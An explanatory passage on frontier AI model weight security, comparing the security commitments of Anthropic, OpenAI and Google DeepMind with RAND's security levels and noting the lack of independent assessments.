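There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker breaking into a leading developer and taking a frontier model's full weights. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they know about never become public. A developer might not notice a careful theft, and a thief who used the weights privately would leave outsiders little to find.

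### What the developers claim

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a policy that requires stronger security for more dangerous models, but only Google's refers directly to RAND's levels. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection equivalent to SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities, rising to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not establish what protection Google's current models have.

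Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 measures that included two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. The company did not claim protection against the most sophisticated state attackers, or against employees with access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-3 was therefore meant to provide less protection from insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

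OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required a "High" standard of security for models with abilities it rated High, but did not match this standard to a RAND level. In an older statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it offers its most capable models through an API to keep the weights under control. This keeps the files away from customers but does not show which attackers the company could stop. Companies revise these policies, so a commitment from 2025 may no longer apply.

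None of the three companies appears to have published an outside assessment of its weight security against RAND's levels. In its 2026 work on know-how, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Publishing details of a company's defences would help attackers, but an independent tester could report which kinds of attack the company had withstood without revealing how those defences work.
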